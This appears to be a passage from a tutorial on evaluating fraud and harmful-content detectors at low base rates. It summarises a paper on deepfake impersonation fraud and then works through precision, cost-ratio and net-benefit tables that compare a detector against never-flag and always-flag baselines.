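*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes reporting precision at several plausible base rates, since nobody knows the true rate precisely. The paper is about fraud in which a caller uses a fake voice or video to impersonate someone, such as a chief executive urgently requesting a money transfer. Ho, Khushu and Raza argue that evaluators should measure whether a defence stops the victim from complying, because identifying a fake doesn't help after the money has gone.

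They call the share of attacks that fail the attack prevention rate, and the share of legitimate calls that proceed without interruption the benign pass-through rate, which is 1 − F. Their table assumes 100,000 calls and an attack prevention rate of 90%. The last column, which follows from their figures, gives the lowest cost ratio at which the defence beats having none, if every prevented attack would otherwise have succeeded:

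| Base rate | Benign pass-through | Attacks | Prevented | Legitimate calls interrupted | Precision | Lowest cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

The first, second and fourth rows show the same defence. Ho and colleagues suggest giving separate figures for kinds of request with different base rates, and checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks are more common.

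Ho and colleagues include a trivial policy that detector benchmarks often omit, which is to use no defence. Some attacks fail anyway because the victim is suspicious, so the proposal recommends running the same scenarios without the defence and subtracting those failures. If 30 of the 100 attacks in the second row would have failed anyway, the defence prevented only 60, and its lowest cost ratio would rise from 11 to about 17. Ho and colleagues have not yet built the proposed benchmark or shown that evaluators can label the scenarios consistently.

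### A report on the invented detector

A useful report on a detector first states what counts as one case and what happens after a flag. Suppose a company counts each exchange as one case and refuses flagged requests. It considers one harmful answer as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals but expects a refusal to prevent only half the harm, so the effective cost ratio is 500.

Next come the measured error rates with their intervals, beside the two trivial policies. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, measure savings against a baseline without any prediction or prevention, which corresponds to never flagging. A full report needs the always-flag row as well. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the test on 50 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges gives:

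| Policy | Hit rate | False positive rate | Precision | Cost ratios at which it is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | none flagged | below 106 (84 to 145) |
| Detector | 94% (84% to 98%) | 1.0% (0.82% to 1.2%) | 0.93% | between the two limits |
| Always flag | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | above 165,000 (61,000 to 481,000) |

The company then calculates the net benefit over the plausible cost ratios and base rates, and subtracts the net benefit of the better trivial policy. It can plot the results as curves or set them out in a table. The entries here are in hits per million exchanges, and a question mark means that the sign could change within the intervals for H and F:

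| Base rate | Cost ratio 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −59 (?) | +840 | +929 | +39 (?) | −50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −906 | −6 (?) | +84 | +93 | +4 (?) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −991 | −91 | −0.6 (?) | +8 | +9 |

The negative entries on the left mean performance was worse than never flagging, and the −50 at the top right means it was worse than always flagging. More harmless test cases would reduce the uncertainty most for the three uncertain entries on the left, and more harmful cases would do so for the two on the right.

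Finally, the company reports the base rates at which the detector does worse than having no detector. At a cost ratio of 500, refusing flagged requests is better than having no detector if at least 1 exchange in 34,000 is harmful, even at the unfavourable ends of both intervals. If fewer than 1 in 60,000 are harmful, it is worse even at the favourable ends. With the costs assumed earlier for suspending accounts, the effective cost ratio is only 4, so at all three base rates in the table, suspending accounts based on these flags alone would be worse than never flagging.
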